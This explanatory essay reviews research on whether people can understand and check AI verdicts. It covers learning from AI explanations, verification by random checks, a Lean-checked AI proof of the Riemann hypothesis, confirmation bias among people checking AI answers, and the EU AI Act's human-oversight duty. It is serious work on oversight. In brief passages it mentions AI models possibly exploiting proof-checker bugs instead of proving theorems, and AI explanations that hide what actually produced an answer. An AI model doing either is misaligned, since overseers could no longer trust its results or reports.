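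The tester can prepare similar questions about screening. In the original example, patients died at 70 whether doctors found the cancer at 67 or at 60. The tester can ask what happens to the figures if screening also lets patients live to 72.

Patients now live 12 years after diagnosis instead of 3. Seven of the nine extra years come from the earlier diagnosis, and only two are extra life. With screening, 100 per cent of patients are alive after five years, the same as when screening didn't help anyone, so the improvement doesn't show up in that figure. An official who has only memorised that earlier diagnosis doesn't postpone death will probably struggle, because this time the patients do live longer and the survival figure is still misleading. The questioner has to avoid supplying the missing step, and the official has to answer without asking the AI.

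Having her explain her decision in a new case is better still. Many physics students gave the right answer about the truck by confusing two of Newton's laws. She could likewise decide the dementia case correctly for the wrong reason, and her explanation can show whether she did.

Somebody who knows the subject has to read these answers, so this is more expensive than marking a multiple-choice test. Readers may also be too impressed by fluent writing and too hard on people who express themselves badly. If an official decides a new case correctly but explains it clumsily, the reader should ask her a follow-up question before concluding that she was lucky.

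## Can people apply what they got from an AI to new cases?

In several recent experiments, people who had let an AI solve problems for them did worse on the next problems than people who had worked alone. When researchers designed the AI's help to teach, people sometimes did better. But few of these experiments tested what an overseer needs. The official in the screening example has to take a particular reason, that an earlier diagnosis raises survival figures without postponing death, and apply it only to the proposals it fits. Most researchers instead tested a general skill, such as calculating with fractions or spotting false news, which people already had to some degree before using the AI. A low score on such a test may only mean that people missed some practice or lost interest, not that they misunderstood something the AI explained.

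### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

One of the few tests of whether people can apply particular ideas from an AI comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its internal workings for ideas that human players don't seem to use (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). They kept an idea only if another AI could learn it from examples and it contained something missing from human games. They then picked positions where the idea mattered.

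Four of the world's best players, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, each chose moves in 12 or 16 of these positions, four for each idea. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that drew on the same ideas. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The paper gives percentages, from which the numbers of positions can be calculated.

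| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying, in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

One idea involved improving your own pieces while hampering the opponent's. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where Black would push a pawn to chase it away, then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn push later left Black's king exposed. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's move in all four practice positions for this idea but found it in two of the four new ones. In one of those two, the right move forced an enemy rook into passive defence before White started an attack on the other side of the board.

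The players saw only moves, with no explanation in words, and had to work out the ideas themselves, so unlike the official, they couldn't have passed by repeating a phrase.

With so few positions, one player's score means little. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single position. By luck alone, a player with a 35 per cent chance of finding each move would get scores that differ by two or more on two sets of 12 about half the time. Together, the four players went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52, which is harder to put down to luck. But the new positions may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied.

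A control group could have settled this by studying the practice positions without AlphaZero's moves and then trying the new ones. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves for unrelated ideas would also have helped. AlphaZero puts less weight than humans do on losing pieces and more on space and activity. If the second group had improved as much as the players in the study, it would have suggested that those players had probably picked up these general preferences rather than the particular ideas.

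The scores also didn't fully reflect what the players understood. One player chose AlphaZero's move in a practice position but overlooked part of the plan behind it, and later failed a new position on the same idea. Schut and colleagues noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the new positions but then chose a different one. These answers counted as wrong, although the players may have learned the idea and trusted their usual strategies more.

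### Predicting an AI's next answer

An official who sees AI verdicts on several related questions may carry over too much from one to the next. In *Transferable XAI* (explainable AI), Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) tested a way to prevent this. In one version of the test, an AI predicted people's risk of diabetes and heart disease from facts such as age, blood sugar and body mass index. Participants learned how much weight the AI gave each fact for one disease, then estimated what it would predict for the other.

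For the other disease, some participants saw no weights, some saw the original disease's weights again, and some saw the correct new weights. The rest saw how to turn the old weights into the new ones. For example, in the change from diabetes to heart disease, BMI counted about the same, age counted 1.6 times as much, and blood sugar counted about a fifth as much and in the opposite direction.

Wang and colleagues first watched small groups of students do these tasks. When the students had no new weights, they tended to reuse the old ones. In a variant where the AI received different facts about the same people, one student copied the old weights by screen position, even where that position now held a different fact. The official makes a similar mistake when objecting to a count of deaths because survival figures mislead.

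In the main experiment, with 400 people, those who saw how the weights changed were the best at estimating the AI's predictions for the other task and at describing how the weights differed. The results were weaker in a second experiment, in which 222 people dealt with a change in the facts, such as weight and height replacing BMI and blood pressure. In that experiment, people who saw how the weights related predicted the AI's answers about health risks no better than people who saw only the new weights.

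Participants made each estimate twice, first with the explanation hidden and then with it on the screen. The main comparison combines the two estimates, so it partly reflects what people could do with the explanation in view. The later questions about how the weights differed tested only what they could do unaided.

The experiment also measured whether people could predict the AI's answers, not whether those answers were right. Taken at face value, the weights in the example mean that higher blood sugar lowers a person's predicted risk of heart disease, but doctors consider high blood sugar a risk factor. A participant who learned this weight perfectly would still have scored well. Wang and colleagues admit that if an AI has learned a false connection, their explanations will pass it on. An official who can predict the AI's verdict on the next screening programme still has to decide whether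 to believe it.

### Explaining why the obvious answer is wrong

Concept inventories use common mistakes as wrong options, and an AI can use such mistakes in its explanations too. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. One of them, Natalie, is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI said that many people would choose resistance training for her, but it recommended pilates. It explained only the difference between the two, which is that pilates does more for flexibility.

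The researchers predicted the popular choice from answers that other people had given without help. An ordinary explanation would have listed everything in favour of pilates, including points on which resistance training is just as good. For the official, the explanation would contrast "patients live longer after diagnosis, so screening works" with the AI's conclusion and explain where they differ.

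The analysis covered 628 people. They judged five cases alone, then 14 with one of the kinds of help in the table, then five new cases alone. The scores for the new cases are adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Help with the 14 cases | Correct on the new cases |
|---|---|
| AI's choice contrasted with the popular one | 47% |
| AI's choice contrasted with the participant's own, after they had chosen | 43% |
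| AI's choice contrasted with a random one | 41% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

People scored 8 percentage points higher (0.4 of a question out of five) when the explanation contrasted the AI's choice with the popular one than when it gave only the reasons for the AI's choice. Explanations that gave only reasons were not reliably better than no AI at all. It is less clear whether the contrast has to involve a common mistake, because the 6-point advantage over a contrast with a random alternative could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even the random alternatives were fairly sensible, since most exercises suit a person in some way.

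The new cases tested a general skill, how to match exercises to people, and participants took the test straight after the practice. The group without AI also had no explanations to learn from. The experiment shows that one kind of AI explanation taught more than another, but a good textbook might have taught as much.

The explanations also didn't help people notice when the AI was wrong. The researchers made the AI recommend a poor exercise in about four of the 14 cases. People followed the bad advice 54 to 59 per cent of the time, whichever explanation they got. They chose the right exercise in 14 per cent of these cases, while people without AI did so in 29 per cent. The test was harsh in one respect, because when the AI was wrong, the popular choice it offered for comparison was wrong too. But an official could similarly learn a lot from an AI's explanations of good verdicts and still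 accept a bad one.

The AI was a simulation built from an exercise specialist's judgements. GPT-4, a model from 2023, only put the simulation's reasons into words, so a newer model would probably have written smoother explanations with the same content.

### When the AI just gives the answer

Most people who use an AI at work or school have no teacher designing its explanations. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) summarises the results. Students with unrestricted access did better during practice than students who never had the AI, but worse afterwards, when they had to work without it. A tutor version that supported students' own work avoided most of this harm. That is a modest achievement for a tutor, since it only brings students back towards the level of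 those who practised without AI.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in adults in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. People solved fraction problems such as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10) with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had the solutions, so people could get one by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the same three new problems alone. A separate experiment used reading comprehension questions, five for practice and three for the test.

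| Task | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved after working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a test at the start | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone with the AI could pass this check without being able to do fractions. The check excluded 26 per cent of the people who worked alone and only 3 per cent of the AI users, so the group working alone lost more of its weakest members. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they checked people's ability before anyone had the AI. This check excluded similar shares of both groups, and the gap fell to 6 points.

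Some people also stopped trying. In the original fractions experiment, AI users skipped 20 per cent of the final problems and got about 23 per cent wrong, while the others skipped 11 per cent and got 15 per cent wrong. Nobody lost money by skipping, and someone who has just been able to get every answer from an AI may not see the point of working one out. Liu and colleagues consider this loss of persistence as important as the wrong answers. But a skipped problem doesn't show whether the person could have solved it, so the test partly measured motivation.

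#### Hints and answers

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the repeat of the fractions experiment, the 61 per cent of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the AI, which suggests that hints do no harm.

However, the remaining 12 per cent said they hadn't used the AI at all, and they solved 89 per cent. The people without AI had practised in much the same way but solved 77 per cent, so the difference probably comes from the people themselves. The easy test at the start had shown no significant difference between the groups. If the people who ignored the AI were 12 points better for reasons that test missed, the people who asked for hints could have been 11 points better than the answer-seekers for similar reasons. Only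 an experiment that randomly assigns people to get hints or answers could show whether the type of help made the difference.

Fractions are also a skill people learned at school, whereas the official reading about lead time is learning something new. This makes her more like the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). Shen and Tamkin randomly gave some of the programmers an AI assistant while they all learned Trio, a code library for programs that handle several tasks at once. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and none had used Trio. They completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz on skills such as reading code and finding errors in it.

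The AI users averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Using the AI didn't save a statistically significant amount of time. People who asked it about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. But participants chose how to use the AI, and each group was so small that a few strong programmers could account for much of the difference.

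The Decoder notes that the people without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio, which apparently helped them understand it. An AI that prevents every error also removes the chance to see where an idea stops working. The official may have the same problem if the AI shows her only examples that its reason explains neatly.

### Judging claims without the AI

In the experiments on news and health claims, people had to accept or reject what they read, much as an overseer does. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), people discussed possible misinformation with an AI over four weeks. While they had the AI's help, their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average. But when they judged new items alone straight after using the AI, their accuracy had fallen by 15.3 points by the fourth week. When they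 judged new items before using the AI, their accuracy did not change significantly.

People's scores before using the AI stayed stable, which suggests they had not lost the ability to recognise false news. The drop may instead be a temporary effect of having just used the AI. It occurred mostly on false items, and the researchers suggest that people who had come to trust the AI stopped being suspicious. Trattner points out that no group went through the four weeks without AI, so boredom or harder items could also explain the drop. The stable scores are still disappointing, because four weeks of good explanations apparently taught people nothing they could use on their own.

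Trattner also reports results from a study in which 552 American adults were randomly assigned to three groups, each of which judged ten health claims for practice. One group saw the AI's answer at once. Another saw the evidence and had to make an initial judgement before seeing the answer. The third practised with sources and no AI. After a median of eight days, 474 people came back and judged 16 new claims, with evidence but no AI answers.

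The study did not detect an advantage for people who had to think before seeing the answer, though many teachers would expect one. The answer-first group did somewhat better in the study. The odds of a right answer in the evidence-first group were 0.79 times those in the answer-first group, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.62 to 1.00. If the answer-first group got 70 per cent right, for instance, its odds would be 70 to 30, and multiplying those by 0.79 gives about 65 per cent right for the evidence-first group, with an interval from about 59 to 70 per cent.

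So seeing the evidence first probably didn't help much, and it may have done harm. Trattner does not call the two methods equal, since a gap of more than five points remains possible. The groups also differed in more than the order of events, including how much feedback they got and whether they could revise their judgements. Everyone practised, so the comparison doesn't show whether either AI group learned anything. The AI's answers were always correct, so people never had to catch a mistake.

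Right after the practice, people in both AI groups judged eight more claims, four with the AI and then four without. Accuracy fell from 89 to 69 per cent in the answer-first group and from 92 to 64 per cent in the evidence-first group. The drop looks like dependence on the AI, but people may also have been tired, because the claims without AI always came last. Trattner proposes a stricter way of making both comparisons.

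### Finding errors in code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested whether people understand work they have produced with an AI. Each of 35 students, academics and professional programmers wrote one short program alone and produced another with Qwen3-32B, a small open model far weaker than the best current ones. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a finished program for the third task, and asked the participants to find them. The participants had never seen the third program and did not know beforehand that they would have to look for errors.

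| Program | Errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The AI had saved people about ten minutes of programming, and they lost only half a minute on a short program. But they also missed more errors, and a missed error can waste far more than ten minutes.

The planted errors were new to the participants, but two of the programs weren't, so people could find an error by remembering the original line. They reported finding 59 per cent of the errors they caught in their own code this way, and 34 per cent of those they caught in the AI's. Out of every 100 errors planted in their own code, they therefore caught about 52 from memory and roughly 76 per cent of the other 48. Out of every 100 planted in the AI's code, they caught about 27 from memory and roughly 72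 per cent of the other 73.

By this estimate, recall accounted for most of the difference between the two kinds of code. The calculation is rough, since it multiplies averages and relies on people knowing how they found each error. Oertel and colleagues accept that they may have partly measured memory, but note that people who rated their understanding higher also found errors faster. A test of whether people could adapt their program to a new requirement would have depended less on memory.

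People who relied more on the AI, keeping more of its code and pasting more of the task description into the chat, also took longer to find each error. Oertel and colleagues cite a related experiment by Nishant Balepur and colleagues, in which 54 students built a website using either a chatbot or a coding agent, which does most of the coding itself. The students with the agent scored much lower on questions about what their own code was for.

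### Why some kinds of help worked better

The experiments seem to contradict each other partly because the participants had different amounts to learn. People who could already do fractions had little to gain from the AI's answers and could get out of practice or lose interest. The grandmasters had found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves, and people choosing exercises without help got about 30 per cent right, so both groups had a lot to learn. So does the official who has never heard of lead time, and she has no practised skill to lose. The fractions results may therefore overstate the danger to her, though the Trio results suggest that an AI can also stop beginners from learning.

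The comparison groups also had different opportunities to learn. The people who did fractions alone saw the correct solution after each mistake, and the programmers without AI had error messages to learn from. The people who chose exercises without AI had no such explanations. These differences make AI help look worse in the experiments on fractions and Trio, and better in the one on exercise. How good the AI looks for an official likewise depends on what she would have had without it, which might be an hour with an epidemiologist or no explanation at all.

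Complete answers did badly in mathematics, reading and programming. Hints, questions about concepts, the mathematics tutor and contrasts with common mistakes did better. Of these, researchers assigned only the tutor and the contrasts at random, so they are the safest examples to follow. More effort isn't always better. People who had to judge the evidence before seeing the AI's answer did no better a week later, and making people choose before they saw the contrast in the exercise experiment brought no extra benefit. An explanation that deals with the mistake a person is likely to make seems to help more than an extra step before they see it.

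None of the experiments gave people a single verdict with its reason and then tested whether they both used the reason where it applied and set it aside where it didn't. The experiment with chess positions came closest to testing whether people use a reason where it applies. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, students carried over weights that no longer applied, which shows how people can fail to set aside what they learned.

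Most of the tests came within minutes of the AI's help, when the idea was still fresh but so was the annoyance of losing the AI, which could distort the results in either direction. Studies over longer periods provide weaker evidence about the cause. Trattner cites an analysis of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, in which those who took up AI got higher homework marks but lower marks in closed-book exams. He also cites a study in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without AI afterwards. Other things may have changed in the meantime, such as which patients they examined.

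## Must an overseer understand a verdict, or is checking it enough?

People often can't apply what an AI told them to the next case, but overseers don't always need to understand a verdict to check it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 1,022,117 takes some work. But if an AI gives 1,009 and 1,013, anyone with a calculator can confirm the answer without knowing how the AI found it.

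Checking can also catch errors that understanding can't. An official who understands lead-time bias perfectly will still decide wrongly if the AI made up the ages at death, and could discover that only by checking the patients' records. A good check also doesn't depend on the AI being honest about its reasoning. An AI's explanation can leave out what actually produced its answer, and the explanations in the exercise experiment didn't stop people from following bad advice. Checking can be much quicker too, which matters if an official receives dozens of verdicts a week.

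### Accepting a claim without understanding it

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes how a person could safely accept a claim that they couldn't have worked out themselves. The idea comes from computer science, where a weak computer can check answers from a powerful but untrusted one by sending it further questions.

In the main example, an AI draws up a conference schedule that it says has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement for a conflict-free schedule, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. She then picks one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, the check fails and she rejects the schedule. If the check passes, she picks another requirement. She accepts the schedule once enough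 checks have passed, and rejects it if she runs out of time first.

The AI's explanations may help the overseer decide what to check, but they never count as evidence. A passed check is evidence because a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, regardless of what the AI said.

The method works better for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose matrix *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their product has the rows (2, 3) and (4, 7), but the AI gives (2, 3) and (4, 8). The person picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by it, and multiplies *A* by the result. She then multiplies the AI's answer by the same column. If the AI is right, the two results must match.

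| Random column | Using *A* and *B* | Using the AI's answer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (3, 7) | (3, 8) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (5, 11) | (5, 12) | Fails |

Half of the possible columns reveal the mistake, and at least half do for larger matrices. Each number in the AI's answer affects the result only if the matching number in the random column is 1. Switching the number that matches a wrong entry from 0 to 1 brings in the error, so the two results can't match both before and after the switch.

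A wrong product therefore passes one check at most half the time, and five checks at most 1 time in 32. This assumes that the person makes no mistakes. If she performs each check correctly 98 per cent of the time, a correct product passes all five about 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵), as long as the AI always supplies what she asks for.

Her slips can also let a wrong product through. In the worst case, every check she gets wrong counts as a pass. The chance that a wrong product passes one check is then at most

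1 − *c*(1 − *q*),

where *c* is the chance that she performs the check correctly and *q* is the chance that a correct check misses the error. Here that is 1 − 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.51, so a wrong product passes all five checks up to 1 time in 29.

| Checks | Wrong product accepted, at most | True product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 81.7% |

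Each extra check is another chance to reject a correct product by accident, so more checks are not always better. Someone who wants to accept at most 5 per cent of wrong products and reject at most 10 per cent of correct ones has to do exactly five checks.

How likely an accepted product is to be right depends on how often the AI is wrong, as well as on these percentages. If 90 of every 100 products are wrong, about 3 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 10 correct ones would pass five checks, so about a quarter of the accepted products would be wrong. The person also can't keep restarting a failed review until the product passes, because each restart gives a wrong product another chance to pass.

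An overseer who runs a check on a matrix product learns nothing about why the product is right, and doesn't need to. But somebody had to understand matrices well enough to know that the check works.

#### When checks are too weak or don't exist

Random checks work badly for the conference schedule. If the schedule breaks only one of its 100 requirements, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of testing that one. An organiser who performs 90 per cent of her checks correctly would need more than 300 random checks to get the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5 per cent. She would do better to go through the whole list once.

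Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on people, so the 98 per cent in the example is an assumption. They did run simulations in which one AI questioned another freely, without checks of known strength. On one set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of the 47 wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 first gave, and 101 of the 151 right ones. On a harder set it accepted 32 per cent of the wrong answers and only 25 per cent of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. A stronger pair of models did better on the same questions, and the best current models might do better still. But an official questioning an AI about epidemiology may be closer to Haiku's position, since she too can challenge only what she partly understands.

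Many verdicts have no suitable check. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgements, because these have no agreed truth to test. Whether a city should spend its money on screening or nurses is one such judgement. They also exclude claims whose evidence is unavailable and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. Even when an AI cites a source, checking that the source contains the claim doesn't show that the source is right.

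### A proof that nobody understands

The clearest example of checking without understanding is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

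The next day brought the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement about the proof. Mathlib is Lean's library of mathematics. Two organisations endorsed the statement: the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative. It expresses "full confidence" in the proof, for four reasons:

- Experts had carefully vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.
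- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several programs, some by outsiders and in different programming languages, had checked the proof.

Using several programs helps because they are unlikely to share the same fault. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers this year. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though he hasn't seen one try this without being asked. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

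None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on 28 November that Alpöge had published no explanation in ordinary language and that mathematicians were struggling to follow the code. Alpöge put the length of a written version at 60,000 pages. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

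The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) said that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The joint statement, which appeared about three hours later, dealt with the doubt about correctness. It also partly answered the complaint about responsibility, because the people who certified the proof put their own reputations behind it. It did not address the complaint about understanding.

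#### Should mathematicians accept it?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians should be able to grasp and share a proof. For most of history, anyone who proved a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and others could then build on those ideas. A proof also gave readers a reason to believe the theorem without taking anybody's word for it. De Toffoli and Duede admit that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, but other mathematicians can look for the mistakes because they can understand the proofs.

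Thomas Hales (2026), by contrast, says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that he cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability "in support of science and civilization". He wrote this in October, before the Riemann proof, but the proof is a success by his standard.

An understandable version may also come later. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) discusses similar complaints about the hundreds of proofs that OpenAI released in October. He trained in AI, not mathematics, and thinks critics are changing their standards after AI has met them. He suggests that some AI proofs may have shorter, clearer equivalents, which people could look for by defining recurring patterns once and reusing them. Alpöge himself expects most of his proof to turn out to be unnecessary. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians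 to put less emphasis on being first and more on digesting proofs, until a result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

The two sides want different things from a proof. Many published results begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and anyone who wants to use one only has to know that the hypothesis is true. A mathematician who hopes to solve a related problem needs the ideas behind the proof, and so far nobody can explain them. The worry about taking someone's word is weaker, because other people can repeat the check if they have a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines, his machine ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 500 gigabytes.

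### What a check can miss

A check can be correct and still confirm the wrong claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, looks at the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but someone who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

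The same post shows how small such a mismatch can be. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* if *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of at least 3. Buzzard writes two lines of Lean that look like this theorem but allow zero, and 0³ + 0³ equals 0³. Lean accepts the lines as a statement, but nobody could prove it because it is false. A statement that is accidentally too weak would be more dangerous, since a proof of it could pass every check.

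Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, says that people who aren't experts in Lean find it hard to check whether a proof establishes what its makers claim, and he announces a registry of verified proofs to help them. Spotting a mismatch between the proof and the claim requires understanding the question, even if nobody understands the proof. For example, the experts who vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis knew what the hypothesis says.

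The screening official could make the same mistake. The claim that five-year survival rose from 0 to 100 per cent is true, so every check she made against patients' records would pass. But the city wants to know whether people live longer, and unless she understands lead time, she won't notice that the survival figure doesn't show this.

She also has to know where a verdict stops applying. Suppose she uses the records to confirm that screening didn't postpone any deaths from this cancer. A colleague then proposes screening for a different cancer, which surgeons can cure if it's found early. She can't judge that proposal from her check alone. But if she understands that the first programme failed because earlier diagnosis didn't lead to better treatment, she'll know that the second one might work.

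Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, a decision about screening can also go out of date when circumstances change. If a new drug cures the first cancer, but only in patients who start it before symptoms appear, screening for that cancer will start to save lives. Every record she checked would still be accurate, and nothing about the check would prompt her to reopen the decision.

An AI could list the conditions its verdict depends on and warn the overseer when one of them changes. That would help, but the list would be another verdict, and the overseer would need some understanding to notice if it left out a condition, such as new drugs.

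### Do people check AI answers well?

The case for checking also assumes that people do it properly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this in two experiments, using two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions after interrogating GPT-3.5 about them. The AI's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time and the people's only 71 per cent, so the people would have done better by always accepting its answer.

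Half of the participants had first read the AI's arguments for both options. Reading them made no clear difference overall, but these people did better when the AI was wrong. That is promising, because catching errors is the purpose of oversight. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, so another experiment should test the finding.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They rated how likely each option was to be correct at three points: before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it and after the research. Half of them also got an AI-written list of things to look up, but it did not improve their accuracy, and both groups got about 74 per cent right.

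Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This still happened in the later part of the experiment, when people earned a $15 bonus for nearly every right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. One Lojban question shows how this could happen. It asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed in a single word. The AI's explanation also translated the opening words, "At the funeral, I". Anyone who looked those up could find that the AI had translated them correctly, but both options began the same way, so this was no reason to prefer either.

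Looking up the opening words isn't evidence by Zhang and colleagues' standard, because a wrong answer would pass as easily as a right one. People need to know which facts would count against the answer, and knowing this already takes some understanding of the subject.

Confirmation bias is one possible explanation. Another is that the questions were hard for people without training, and some may have weighed the evidence fairly but misread it. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and got 73 per cent right. Two scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others did very badly. The group was too small to show whether the AI's answers held people back, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random.

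The experiments measured accuracy and confidence, not understanding. Participants never had to apply an AI's reason to a new case, and they could score 75 per cent by always agreeing with the AI. So the experiments don't show that people who understand a subject make better overseers, though they do show that telling people to look into an answer can leave them more certain of a mistake. Today's models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, which may make people even more likely to believe the remaining mistakes.

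### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in education, hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint the text as it stood that year. It says that providers must supply a system in such a way that its overseers can, as far as is appropriate:

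- properly understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system

So the article asks overseers to understand the system and interpret its output, but it doesn't explicitly ask them to understand why a particular verdict is right. An official could know that an AI often misjudges medical statistics and not know whether it has misjudged these. Still, it is hard to see how she could interpret a survival figure "correctly" without knowing about lead time.

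These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Langer and colleagues expect that tests of compliance will fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. A checklist might cover whether someone has told the overseer about overreliance, whether she has had training and whether the system has a stop button. It is easy to use, but a company could pass it even if its overseers missed every error. The freelancers in the second experiment knew that the AI was sometimes wrong, so they would have passed the item on overreliance.

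In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a while, and the testers would record whether they caught its errors and overrode the outputs they should have. This would measure oversight directly, but it is expensive and needs people trained in research. A result from hiring may not hold in medicine, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test when the AI or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest using both a checklist and experiments, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

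Their paper sets out a position and reports no tests of its own. The kind of experiment they describe would also share a limit with Recchia and colleagues' research. Overseers could pass by checking outputs well, and unless the experiment included verdicts used where they no longer apply, it would not show whether overseers would notice this misuse.

### Which decisions need understanding?

Checking a verdict is enough if the claim checked is the one that matters, the check would probably reveal an error, and the answer will stay correct for as long as someone relies on it. The table applies these conditions to some of the decisions above.

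| Decision | Is checking enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a matrix product | Yes | Any error shows up in at least half of the checks |
| Accept a conference schedule | Yes, if the organiser checks every requirement | Random checks would probably miss a single conflict |
| Use a result that depends on the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Experts vetted the statement, and a theorem stays true |
| Rely on a Lean proof whose statement nobody has vetted | No | It may prove something else |
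| Apply the ideas in the Riemann proof to another problem | No | Somebody first has to find out what they are |
| Extend screening because survival rose | No | The figure can be right without anyone living longer |
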